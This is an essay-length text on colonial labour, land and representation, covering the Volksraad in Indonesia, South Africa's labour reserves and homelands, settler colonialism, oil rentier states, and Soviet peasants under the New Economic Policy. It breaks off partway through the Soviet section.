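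In November 1918, with revolution spreading in Europe, the governor-general promised the Volksraad a larger role. Fadlurrahman, in *“Kekacauan November” Hingga Indische Herzieningscommissie*, treats the Volksraad of these years as a place of real political contest. The outcome was much more modest. Schmitz (2023) describes in *Het grote bestuurshervormingswerk* how a commission recommended a much greater say for the population and an end to racial distinctions in law, but a new colonial minister dismissed its report as weak.

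The 1925 reform gave the Volksraad a share in lawmaking, with the right to propose and amend bills and to petition the Crown. It could not hold inquiries, and the governor-general could overrule it. Under the reform, each population group could elect only its own representatives. The Dutch lower house struck out a proposed Indonesian majority, but Indonesian members from conservative and nationalist parties then campaigned together and won. From 1931 Indonesians held 30 of the 60 ordinary seats, against 25 for Europeans.

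Schmitz reports that the government adopted over a third of the council's amendments, and that officials often took its mood into account when drafting measures. This is evidence that the council had influence, but not necessarily that it used it on villagers' behalf, because conservative and European members proposed amendments too. In a 1930 dispute over rubber, Mohammad Husni Thamrin, who led the nationalist members, asked whether the government planned to restrict production to benefit Western companies. He argued that Indonesian smallholders could produce more cheaply than any European plantation and should take over more of the industry. The government's director of agriculture rejected the idea, as did J. Bruineman, who represented Java's sugar employers on the council. The modern sector thus had its own spokesmen there, while the smallholders depended on Thamrin, a city politician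 whom the governor-general had appointed.

Even after the government gave itself the power to ban newspapers in 1931, council members could criticise it without legal consequences, and the press could quote them.

It could not change who ruled. In 1936 it voted 26 to 20 for a petition asking for self-government within the Dutch kingdom, after the sponsor had removed a ten-year deadline to win over some Dutch members. The Dutch government refused the petition two years later. A further commission began hearing Indonesian demands in 1940 and reported only weeks before the Japanese invasion. The only concession it produced was that officials would say "Indonesian" instead of "native".

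## What happened to southern Africa's labour reserves?

A labour reserve is an area set aside for a colonised population, from which workers migrate to mines, farms and towns. Unlike Java's sugar factories, which stood among the villages that served them, the gold mines around Johannesburg drew many of their workers from hundreds of miles away. The mine owners wanted those workers to go home afterwards. South Africa kept its reserves, under various names, until 1994.

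The mines needed a great deal of cheap labour. According to *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa* (Nattrass and Seekings, 2010), their ore was poor and lay deep underground, the price of gold was fixed, and the pay of unskilled black workers was the only cost the owners could control. The paper cites a calculation that doubling black miners' wages would have cut dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds, so the government also benefited from low pay. The mining companies had little reason to compete with each other because they could sell all the gold they produced at the fixed price. Through the Chamber of Mines, founded in 1889, they recruited workers jointly and capped the average wage that any mine could pay black workers.

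### Land, taxes and passes

The Natives Land Act of 1913 set aside about 7 per cent of South Africa for Africans, who were roughly two-thirds of the population, and restricted their right to buy land anywhere else. A law of 1936 allowed the reserves to grow to 13 per cent. Parliament also tried to stop Africans from farming independently outside the reserves by banning cash rents and sharecropping (working an owner's land for part of the crop) on white-owned farms. These changes came more slowly than people often assume. Evans (2025), in *Apartheid and the Bantustans*, describes evictions in the Orange Free State but notes that sharecropping went on for decades elsewhere, partly because many white landowners lived away from their farms or lacked the capital to farm.

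Africans had to pay hut taxes (on each dwelling) and poll taxes (on each man) in cash, so families with nothing to sell had to send someone out to earn it. Pass laws then controlled where that person could go by requiring Africans to have the right documents to live or work in a town.

Mine recruits signed fixed-term contracts and left their families behind. Until the mid-1970s they could not legally quit early, and those who did were treated as deserters, according to *Mines and Migrants in South Africa* (Lucas, 1985). Parliament repealed the law only after American unions boycotted South African coal as the product of indentured labour. Even mines that wanted settled workers could not house many of them. Until 1969, the law allowed gold mines to provide family housing for at most 3 per cent of their South African black workers, Wilson reports in *Quotes from 'Migrant Labour in South Africa'*.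 Because most black workers were foreign, this was about 1 per cent of the total black workforce.

The same economist, Francis Wilson, went through the Chamber's annual reports and found that black miners earned R72 in 1911 and R71 in 1966, both in 1938 values, according to Land Portal's *Francis Wilson*. In *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969* (1972, reissued 2011), Wilson blamed collusion between the mining groups for holding black wages down. White miners had enough bargaining power to take all the gains from higher productivity.

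Labour Research Service's *Appendix 2 to the First Submission of the NUM*, compiled in 1995 for the National Union of Mineworkers, gives a later series of average annual cash earnings in constant 1994 rand, excluding food and lodging. The series shows the same long stagnation and how it ended.

| Year | Black gold miners | White gold miners | White pay as a multiple of black pay | Black workers employed |
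|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 3,882 | 43,447 | 11 | 190,137 |
| 1936 | 3,628 | 46,880 | 13 | 310,073 |
| 1951 | 3,243 | 47,476 | 15 | 298,745 |
| 1970 | 3,546 | 73,883 | 21 | 378,101 |
| 1975 | 10,335 | 86,454 | 8 | 333,405 |
| 1994 | 14,477 | 70,088 | 5 | 317,556 |

The number of black miners doubled between 1911 and 1970 while their pay fell slightly. The Lewis model predicts this pattern when labour is in surplus, so economists had some reason to think the market had produced it.

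### Barber, Arrighi and the "unlimited" supply of labour

The economist William Barber applied the Lewis model to Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). He assumed that an African village could spare half its men for a year at a time without reducing its harvest, because women did most of the routine farm work and the men's tasks were occasional. Employers could therefore hire up to half of the men without raising wages. By Barber's account, they reached this limit in the late 1940s, and real wages began to rise after 1950, as the model predicted.

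Arrighi (1970), in *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective*, replied that Barber had the sequence backwards, because Rhodesia had begun with a shortage of labour and ended with a surplus. Employers ran acutely short of African workers in 1896–1903, 1905–11 and 1916–19. Real wages rose markedly in the first of these periods. Then a speculative boom in Rhodesian mining companies collapsed, and the surviving companies cut costs by joining together to hire labour as a single buyer. By 1922, real wages were lower than in 1904, even though labour had mostly been scarce for the previous fifteen years, which would not happen in a competitive market.

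Barber's defence was that villagers took time to respond to unfamiliar opportunities and had needed "a prodding from the tax-collector". But Africans were already responding by selling food. Before 1904 they grew most of the food eaten at the mines, and by one estimate they sold about £350,000 worth of grain, livestock and other produce in 1903. They also took up new crops for the market and hired out bullocks to haul goods for the mines. Staying on the farm was a sensible choice, since by another estimate from 1903, earning a given sum in wages took about three times as much effort as earning it by selling produce.

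Arrighi also doubted that the men had been idle. They helped plant and harvest, wove cloth, worked iron, and settled disputes over land, which an outsider could easily mistake for idle talk.

The government and employers used political means to close the gap between supply and demand, and African farming fell further behind. Arrighi conceded that labour really was "unlimited" for about two decades after that, and that Rhodesia largely fitted Lewis's model. Clarke (1976) thought even Arrighi had been too easy on the theory, and pointed out that Barber himself admitted employers paid less for labour than it cost to sustain.

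### Did the reserves subsidise employers?

Harold Wolpe, a South African Marxist in exile in Britain, built a theory of apartheid on that last point. His 1972 article appears in Beinart and Dubow's (1995) collection, *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa*. Wages normally have to cover the upkeep of a worker's family, or there will be no next generation of workers. If the family grows part of its own food in a reserve, the employer has to cover only the rest. The family also raises the children, nurses the sick and looks after the old, which saves the employer and the state money. The Chamber of Mines more or less agreed, telling a wage commission in the 1940s that it could get cheap labour only if miners kept going home, because otherwise "the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear".

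Suppose a family needs 100 a year to live. If its plot yields 60, a wage of 40 is enough. If the plot yields only 20, the employer must pay 80 or the family goes hungry, so a more productive plot lets the employer pay less. This is compatible with Lewis's remark that employers gain when peasants are unproductive, because if the plot yields 100 or more, the man has no need to leave and the employer must offer enough to tempt him away. Employers do best somewhere in between, and Wolpe argued that reserve farming had to produce enough to help support the workers but not so much that they stopped migrating.

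Wolpe read the land laws as helping to maintain this balance, whether or not anyone intended them to. The 1913 Act stopped whites from buying up the reserves, and a rule of one plot per man stopped richer Africans from doing the same, so most migrants' families still had land.

The balance did not last. Before 1929 a family of five in the Transkei, the largest reserve, earned about £4 a year from selling surplus produce. By 1948 nearly a third of families in the Ciskei reserve had no land to plough. A 1966 survey reported that almost half of the children born in most reserves died before age five. The share of Africans living in towns nearly doubled between 1911 and 1946, to 23.7 per cent, and many of the new townspeople had no farm to fall back on. Wolpe concluded that apartheid, the programme of the National Party government elected in 1948, was an attempt to keep labour cheap by force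 once the reserves no longer grew enough food to keep it cheap.

The wage figures fit this theory poorly. If the reserves' contribution held pay down, pay should have risen as that contribution shrank, yet black miners earned less in 1951 than in 1936. Wolpe could reply that families went hungry instead, and the child deaths suggest that many did. But then coercion and the wage ceiling were the main things holding pay down long before 1948. The mines also drew on foreign workers, who according to Lucas made up 62 per cent of their black workforce in the early 1970s, many of them from Malawi and Mozambique. Villages in those countries may have subsidised the mines in the way Wolpe described, but South Africa's land laws had not created those villages.

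Historians have since found that white farmers pressed harder for these policies than mine owners did. Evans reports that one detailed study of the 1913 Act found no evidence of a mining lobby behind it, but much evidence of influence from Free State farmers who disliked competing with African farmers. Others object that Wolpe's account leaves out what Africans themselves did. Some chiefs had sent young men to the mines before colonial rule to earn money for guns, and rural communities worked hard to bring their men back.

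Liberal historians had a more basic disagreement with Wolpe. They held that apartheid was a burden on business, which Afrikaner nationalists had imposed for reasons of race. As Friedman recounts in *From Class Room to Class Struggle*, the radicals of the 1970s insisted that English-speaking business had profited from racial domination all along. Rapid growth in the 1960s seemed to prove the radicals right, but growth faltered in the 1970s, and Beinart and Dubow note that it had never been so remarkable compared with growth in other developing countries.

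The effect on business varied by industry. A gold mine sells abroad at a price that doesn't depend on local incomes, so it loses no sales when its workers are poor. A shoe factory selling to South Africans does lose sales, and a shortage of skilled workers hurts it more than it hurts a mine. The liberals were probably right about manufacturing and the radicals about mining and farming, at least until the 1970s. Farmers also had votes in the decisive constituencies, and the National Party owed its narrow victory in 1948 largely to them.

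### From the Cape vote to the homelands

Black men in the Cape could once vote if they met the same qualifications as white men, though few did, and the number was shrinking. Parliament took away this right in 1936, the same year it agreed to enlarge the reserves. Educated Africans had tried for a decade to soften the legislation. From then on, white representatives spoke for Africans in parliament, and a new Natives Representative Council offered advice.

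The Council's members compared it to a "toy telephone". In 1946 they suspended their work until the prime minister agreed to overhaul the racial laws, but the government did not need their advice. Black miners, who were harder for the economy to do without, held a massive strike the same year, and the state used force against them. In 1951 Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge of African affairs, abolished the Council.

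He put chiefs in its place. A 1927 law had already let the government appoint and dismiss them, and had weakened the local assemblies they used to answer to. The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 made them part of the bureaucracy, much as the Dutch had done with village heads in Java. Some chiefs defended their people and refused to carry out orders, but the government usually replaced those it could not win over. Their unpopular duties included culling cattle and moving families into planned villages, and major revolts broke out in Sekhukhuneland in 1958 and Pondoland in 1960.

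From 1959 the government turned the reserves into ten ethnic "homelands", or bantustans, each with its own parliament in which appointed and hereditary chiefs outnumbered elected members. Between 1976 and 1981 four homelands became "independent", and their supposed citizens lost their South African nationality. These four still depended on Pretoria for money, and hardly anyone abroad recognised them. In a sense, formal representation had expanded, since millions of people who had never had a vote could now take part in homeland elections. But their votes gave them no influence over the mines, the pass laws or the division of the land, which the white parliament still controlled.

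### When employers needed fewer people

By the 1960s white farmers were buying machinery and wanted African tenants off their land. The government was also clearing the towns of people it considered unproductive, such as women, the old and the unemployed. Evans gives an estimate of 2.5 million people relocated to the homelands and their fringes between 1960 and 1980. The homelands' population grew from 4.7 million to 11.3 million in those years. The population of Qwaqwa, a tiny homeland, rose from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982. Many of the new settlements had no running water, clinics or work. By then the reserves served largely to hold people whom employers did not want, rather than to produce workers.

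Meanwhile, workers with jobs were gaining ground. Black miners' real pay tripled between 1971 and 1978, and Lucas gives several reasons. The real price of gold nearly tripled by 1974, so the mines could afford to pay more. The mining group Anglo American wanted a more stable workforce, and the press at home and abroad was drawing attention to starvation wages. In 1974 Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, halted recruitment after a plane full of miners crashed, and the number of Malawians in the mines fell from 140,000 to 2,000 in three years. The number of Mozambicans also dropped sharply after Portuguese rule ended in Mozambique. The mine owners decided to depend less on foreigners, so they had to compete for South African workers with factories, which still paid black workers almost twice as much in 1974, according to the Labour Research Service.

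Banda's decision cannot explain the first pay rises, which came earlier, but it shows that he had leverage no homeland chief had, because he could withhold a large share of the workforce at once. The effect on wages soon wore off. By 1979 more South Africans wanted mining jobs than the mines would hire, largely, in Lucas's view, because the government had moved so many people from white farms to the homelands. Real wages barely changed between 1978 and 1980.

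Factory workers had more durable leverage because many lived permanently in town and had skills that took time to replace. Strikes in Durban in 1973 started a revival of black trade unions, with help from radical students, and within a decade the government had allowed unions with black members to register. According to Nattrass and Seekings, employers responded partly by using more machinery and fewer unskilled workers. So the unions' success did little for unemployed people in the homelands, and may have made it harder for them to find work.

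People in the homelands still counted politically. There was little demand for their labour, so they had little to gain by withholding it, but they could make the homelands very hard to govern. Evans argues that unemployment, repression and the spread of schooling radicalised young people there, and that by the late 1980s their resistance was undermining both the homeland governments and apartheid itself.

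### One person, one vote

In 1994 South Africa abolished the homelands and held its first election with equal votes for all adults. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, won easily. People in the old reserves now had full formal representation in a state with a modern tax system, although there was little demand for their labour.

State financial support also grew greatly once they could vote. In 2025 the government paid about 19 million pensions, child grants and disability grants a month, plus a smaller payment to roughly 8 million adults with little or no other income, in a country of some 63 million people. The government was much less successful at creating jobs. About a third of the labour force was officially unemployed in 2025, and the gold mines, which employed 485,000 black workers in 1986, had already cut a third of those jobs by 1994. Schools have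 also been slow to improve. *Invisible Borders*, a study of schools on either side of the old KwaZulu boundary, finds that attending a school in the former homeland still reduces completion by 10 per cent, and that the gap is not closing.

Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, described this as a problem of "two economies", one modern and integrated with the world, the other poor and structurally disconnected from it. In his view, the government had to connect them through training, credit and public works. Critics on the left replied that there was only one economy, which had made some people rich by making others poor. Wolpe had made much the same objection to the idea of a dual economy thirty years earlier.

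The critics' case is very strong as history, since land laws and migrant labour caused much of the Transkei's poverty. Mbeki's picture fits the present better. Nattrass and Seekings argue that by the end of the century the main divide was between people with jobs and people without them. It is hard to see how employers profit from people they don't intend to hire. But "disconnected" is still a poor word for households that live on grants and money sent home by relatives in town.

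The chiefs also survived. Many had moved towards the ANC in the late 1980s, and *'One chief, one vote'* describes how some of them skilfully combined tradition with the language of liberation. The ANC had reasons to welcome them. In the former homelands of the Eastern Cape, it won 81 per cent of the vote in 2009 and 82.5 per cent in both 2014 and 2019. Kimmie's *Chief cause of worry* (2019) calls these figures an electoral gold mine.

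De Kadt and Larreguy (2014), in *Agents of the Regime?*, find that the ruling party does better in the homelands when it and the chiefs are politically aligned. They reason that chiefs whose power depends on the state have an incentive to back whichever party can protect that power and pay them. They estimate that chiefs add 8.2 percentage points to the ANC's share of the homeland vote. This is about 4.5 per cent of all the party's votes, which was enough at the time to affect whether the ANC could amend the constitution by itself.

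An effect of 8 points is large, but it leaves most of the ANC's support in these areas unexplained. People had good reasons of their own to vote for the party that had ended apartheid and expanded the grants. The chiefs also could not guarantee the party a majority, since its national share fell to about 40 per cent in 2024.

The interests of villagers and chiefs conflict most clearly over land, so land is a better test of villagers' voice than the grants are. The government has often sided with the chiefs on it. A 2003 law preserved some of the tribal boundaries and institutions inherited from apartheid, as Politicsweb's *Verwoerd's last laugh* points out. The chiefs' congress, which ANC organisers helped to found, still lobbies for more power and pay, often at the expense of democratic rights, according to Africa Is Country's *The strange non-death of Bantustans* (2023). Parliament, where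 the ANC had a large majority, passed a further law on communal land in 2004. Rural communities challenged that law in court, and the judges struck it down before it came into operation.

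## What happened where the modern sector wanted land or minerals but little local labour?

South African employers wanted African workers for most of a century before the government began moving people whom nobody planned to hire. North American settlers, who wanted farmland, and oil companies around the world had much less use for local labour from the start. The inhabitants therefore could not protect themselves by refusing to work, and any leverage they had must have come from something else.

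### When Europeans needed Native hunters

In the north of the continent, fur traders came before the settlers. They mainly wanted beaver, which European hatters made into felt. Native Americans did all the trapping in the eighteenth-century trade around Hudson Bay, according to Carlos and Lewis's *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*. The English Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, waited at its coastal posts for Native hunters and middlemen to bring furs, while French traders went inland to meet the hunters.

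The average price of a beaver pelt in London rose from about 5 shillings in the 1710s to over 12 by the 1750s. Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, compared the regions around three Hudson's Bay Company posts. French traders competed for furs around Fort Albany and York Factory, so the company's managers there paid hunters more, and the hunters responded by killing more beaver than the population could sustain. Around Churchill, which had no French competition, the beaver population also declined, but without overharvesting.

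Competition therefore raised the hunters' pay but also depleted the beaver. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver skins a year between 1700 and 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770.

Europeans also needed Native allies in war. Richard White's 1991 book *The Middle Ground* describes how the French and the Algonquian peoples around the Great Lakes built an alliance that neither could impose on the other. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, highlights White's political condition for the alliance, that "whites could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". Each side had to learn enough of the other's reasoning to persuade it. Deloria thinks the idea applies to few other places because it depends on a rough equality of power, which is rare.

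That equality did not last. Britain conquered New France in 1763. Merchants in Montreal kept competing for furs until 1821, when their company merged with the Hudson's Bay Company. The merged company was the only buyer in the region until the late 1840s. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains that it paid hunters in goods, so they had to sell their furs at the post where they wanted to shop. Farther south, the War of 1812 was the last in which a European power wanted Native allies against the United States.

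### When settlers wanted the land

Settlers who wanted to farm had no use for a Native hunter's skills, and Native farmers occupied land the settlers wanted. The Cherokee of Georgia and the neighbouring states had farms, a newspaper and, from 1827, a written constitution modelled on the American one. The United States had recognised their territory in treaties, but they had no votes in Congress. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. Two years later the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began driving out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom some 4,000 died by the usual estimate.

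The narrow vote shows that the Cherokee had many sympathisers, but they had no other source of leverage. The cotton planters who took over much of the South's Native land needed a great deal of labour, but they got it by bringing in enslaved people. A modern sector can thus need many workers and still not need the people who live where it expands.

Patrick Wolfe, an Australian historian, built a general theory on this difference. E-International Relations summarises it as the claim that most colonisers preserved the societies they conquered to exploit them, while settlers wanted the land and meant to stay. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argues that settler colonialism is always "eliminatory" but not always genocidal. Settlers can also eliminate a people as a separate society by dividing its common land into private plots, sending its children to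 boarding schools, or absorbing its members as citizens.

The United States did all of these things. An 1887 law began breaking up reservations into individual plots, and Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Congress made all American Indians citizens in 1924, but most of this land, their main asset, was already gone, so formal representation came too late to protect it.

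Historians have objected that Wolfe's theory makes the outcome look planned and inevitable. In Australia, diseases such as smallpox killed more Aboriginal people than any deliberate policy did. Wolfe could answer that a drive for land destroys societies whether or not anyone intends it. He would find it harder to explain settlers who wanted both land and workers, as South Africa's white farmers did. Cattle stations in northern Australia also relied on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they paid little or nothing, and the stockmen's families often stayed on their ancestral land. After a tribunal ordered equal pay in 1966, many stations, which were also mechanising, dismissed the men and forced their families off the land.

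The stockmen had almost no bargaining power, but as long as the stations needed them, they could stay.

### Tania Li and the people nobody needs

The anthropologist Tania Li (2009) argues in *To Make Live or Let Die?* that a similar problem exists in present-day Asia, where many rural people have lost their land and no new factory jobs have appeared for them. She calls them "surplus" to the needs of capital and rejects the term "labour reserve". The distinction matters because an employer who draws on a labour reserve has at least some interest in keeping the people in it alive.

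Governments often expect displaced people to find work on the new plantation or in a city. Future Earth's *When the land is needed, but the people are not* (2019) reports that Li calls this belief "comforting" but wrong. The belief assumes that the rest of the world will repeat the Industrial Revolution, when people who left the countryside could find work in towns.

Li's best-known case is in the highlands of Sulawesi, Indonesia, where highlanders in the 1990s began planting cacao on hillsides they had previously shared. The trees turned the plots into private property, and within a generation some families had accumulated land while their neighbours had lost theirs, without any company or army seizing it. Hardly anyone wanted to hire the people who had lost their land. In *Surplus Populations*, Li responds to the usual prediction that farmers move into factories by remarking that new factory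 jobs in China are no help to people in Sulawesi.

Li compares India and Indonesia to explain who keeps dispossessed people alive when employers do not need them, and why. In India, campaigners won food programmes under the slogan of a "right to food". In Indonesia, the massacre of the organised left in 1965 had deprived the dispossessed of defenders. On Li's account, employers had equally little need for the poor in both countries, and political organisation explains why India's poor received more protection.

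Some anthropologists think "surplus" is the wrong word for people who scrape a living outside formal jobs. Cowan, Campbell and Kalb (2023) argue in *Theorizing peripheral labor* that these people are an integral, if often hidden, part of how capitalists make money. Even if that is true, it may not give them much more leverage, since a waste picker who adds to a recycling company's profits is still easy to replace.

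People without wages depend all the more on land. Graf, in *Surplus Populations and Socio-Ecological Conflicts in Latin America*, makes this connection in a study of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people in southern Chile who have long fought to recover land. Li concludes that governments should reject any scheme that takes rural people's land, unless someone creates vast numbers of jobs or a global basic income shares out the wealth from ventures that need few workers.

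### How oil can free a government from its taxpayers

An oil field can fund an entire government while employing very few people. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income a rentier state, where "rent" means income far above the cost of production. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) takes a widely used definition from Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it.

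The theory starts from early modern England and France, where kings had to bargain with the people they taxed. Many historians trace representative government to this bargaining. A ruler with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, so they have less reason to demand a say and little or no tax to withhold if he refuses. He can spend the money on public jobs and favours, which reduces discontent further, or on police.

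Ross cites Jill Crystal's research on Kuwait and Qatar, where oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. But the political scientist John Waterbury doubted the link between tax and representation in the Middle East. He argued that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts, but hardly ever a demand that governments account for the money.

People in a rentier state may live well, but they have little protection if the state's revenue falls. When oil prices fell in 2020, the Saudi government tripled its value-added tax to 15 per cent and stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, without a vote by any elected body.

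### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports as a share of the economy five years earlier. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic the country had been before. Being as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait were in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and the money from crops goes mostly to private sellers.

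The weakness of such a comparison is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) centres on this objection. They gathered data on 163 countries going back to 1800, used fixed effects, and found no sign that oil or minerals had held democracy back. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of them. It went with more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

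Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data. One problem they found was that the histories of the 53 countries lack a control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil democratized much faster.

The second problem is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. A handful of foreign companies had controlled the industry and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the oil fields or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, this raised the governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

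Andersen and Ross therefore looked for a change around 1980, and found one even with fixed effects. Between 1940 and 1980, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was about 1.7 per cent with or without oil. Between 1981 and 2002, it was 3.7 per cent for countries without significant oil, 1.6 per cent for oil producers and 0.7 per cent for the largest producers. Over 22 years, the first two rates imply a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic without significant oil and a 29 per cent chance with it.

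The timing is good evidence for the rentier theory, because oil seems not to have affected democracy until rulers controlled the revenue. It is not proof, because Andersen and Ross lacked the data to show that nationalisation caused the change, and their estimate depends heavily on the year they assume the change happened. An increase in oil income of one standard deviation lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Other researchers find the effect only in the Middle East, which might mean that something else about the region is responsible.

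A study within a single country avoids many of these difficulties. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, examined about 950 Brazilian municipalities that receive royalties from offshore oil. A fixed formula based on geography, population and the oil price sets each one's share, so local politicians cannot influence it. Although voters kept their formal rights throughout, the money helped sitting politicians win re-election, particularly where the institutions meant to check them were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

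In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus among researchers on whether there is a general political resource curse, but they do see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian governments. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they study Guyana, which held competitive elections before its recent oil boom, and conclude that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

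### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as countries that did well out of their resources. In both, as in Alaska, people could vote before the money arrived.

When oil companies made the first major find in Norway in 1969, parliament had controlled the government since 1884 and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Bhavnani and colleagues cite the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that Norway's established institutions corrected mistakes and kept politicians from fighting over the oil revenue. The country was also already rich enough that it did not urgently need a new source of revenue.

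The Norwegian government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, it should normally spend only the fund's expected real return, which it now estimates at 3 per cent a year. This spending covers roughly a quarter of the national budget. Norwegians receive no individual payments from the fund. They still pay high taxes, which cover most of the rest of the budget, so the government still needs them as taxpayers. Norway is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

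Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. It had held its first general election the year before, and its chiefs had long consulted their people in a public assembly, the *kgotla*. Prospectors found a major diamond deposit in 1967. That year the government began transferring mineral rights from the tribes to the nation, and it later acquired half of the main mining company. Diamond revenue paid for schools, clinics and roads.

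Botswana's voters can evidently change their government, although one party won every election for 58 years. Until 2024, a sceptic could have compared the country with those Brazilian towns where windfalls kept incumbents in office. Diamond sales slumped from 2023, partly because of competition from laboratory-grown stones, and in 2024 voters threw the party out. It left peacefully. But the election could not raise the price of diamonds, and the new government inherited a large deficit. In August 2025 it declared a public health emergency because hospitals were short of medicines.

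Oil companies struck oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, nine years after Alaska became a state. The state quickly spent the $900 million it received for drilling rights there, and in 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of future mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the fund's earnings have paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children. The state also abolished its income tax.

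The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, which cut the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that dividends need the legislature's approval every year like any other spending. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy became governor after promising to restore the full amount, but legislators have generally preferred to spend more of the earnings on schools and other services.

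| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The 2022 and 2024 figures include special payments for energy costs, and 2022 was an election year with high oil prices. Under the formula still in state law, the 2025 dividend would have been roughly $3,800. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought more than three times as much.

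Alaskans' votes have thus preserved the dividend but not its size. But the officials who cut it were elected, and they spent much of the money on services that other Alaskans wanted. Saudis who lost their allowance in 2020 had no comparable say in what replaced it.

### Removal, a dole or a share

Alaska also shows how people whose labour nobody needs can avoid removal. Alaska Natives had never signed away most of their land. In 1966 the federal government stopped transferring disputed land until Congress had dealt with their claims, and the oil companies could not build a pipeline across it without legal risk. In 1971 Congress gave Native corporations 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, and in return Alaska Natives gave up all their other claims.

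The Cherokee also had a good legal case, and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour. But Jackson wanted them gone and could ignore the court, while in 1971 both the oil companies and the government wanted a quick settlement. A right to land gave people leverage when officials would enforce it and delay hurt somebody powerful.

A democracy that shares its mineral wealth may still remove a small minority from its land. In 1997 and 2002 Botswana's government moved San people, many of whom lived by hunting and gathering, out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. It cited conservation and the cost of services, but campaigners suspected that it wanted the reserve's diamonds. The San were too few to threaten the government at an election. In 2006 the High Court ruled that officials had removed them unlawfully, but the government then let only the people named in the case return freely.

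For larger groups, the order of events seems to matter most. People in Norway, Botswana and Alaska could already vote out their governments when the money arrived, so politicians had to compete over how to share it. The Gulf's rulers faced no such pressure when their money arrived and could decide for themselves how much to hand out. This is only a tendency, since Indonesia and Nigeria both moved towards democracy in the late 1990s despite decades of oil income. In Indonesia the change followed a financial crisis that left President Suharto unable to keep buying support.

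## Did Soviet peasants pay for industrialisation, and why could they not refuse?

Unlike a government with enough oil, the Soviet government of the 1920s could not ignore its farmers. In 1928 agriculture employed 87 per cent of the country's workers and produced 48 per cent of its output, according to *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024). The state owned the large factories, the banks and foreign trade, but peasants worked nearly all the farmland, and the towns depended on the food that peasants chose to sell.

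Peasant parties won the only free election of the Soviet era. In late 1917 the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, took 39.2 per cent of the vote and a Ukrainian sister party took 12.4 per cent, while the Bolsheviks took 23.8 per cent. The Bolsheviks shut down the elected assembly after one day, and from then on the peasants' political influence depended on their grain.

### Who held the grain

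During the civil war the Bolsheviks seized whatever grain they considered surplus. Peasants responded by planting less, and by 1921 the sown area was about 35 per cent smaller than in 1916, as Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) recount in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*. With famine spreading and peasants in revolt, Lenin gave way, and his New Economic Policy (NEP) let peasants sell their crops freely. They won this concession without having any real say in government.

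Soviet peasants did well under the New Economic Policy. They had divided up the landlords' estates and owed less in rent and tax, so they ate better and sold less grain. In 1927–28 the state collected a little over 10 million tons of grain and more than 50 million stayed in the villages, according to Harrison's *Soviet Agriculture and Industrialisation* (1996).

The state could still take more from peasants through prices. Suppose a plough costs 10 sacks of grain. If the state lowers the price of grain by a fifth and raises the price of ploughs by a quarter, the plough costs 15.6 sacks. A farmer who buys one loses the extra 5.6 sacks, just as if they had been taken in tax. The gap between the two prices is called the price scissors, because their lines on a graph open like a pair of blades.

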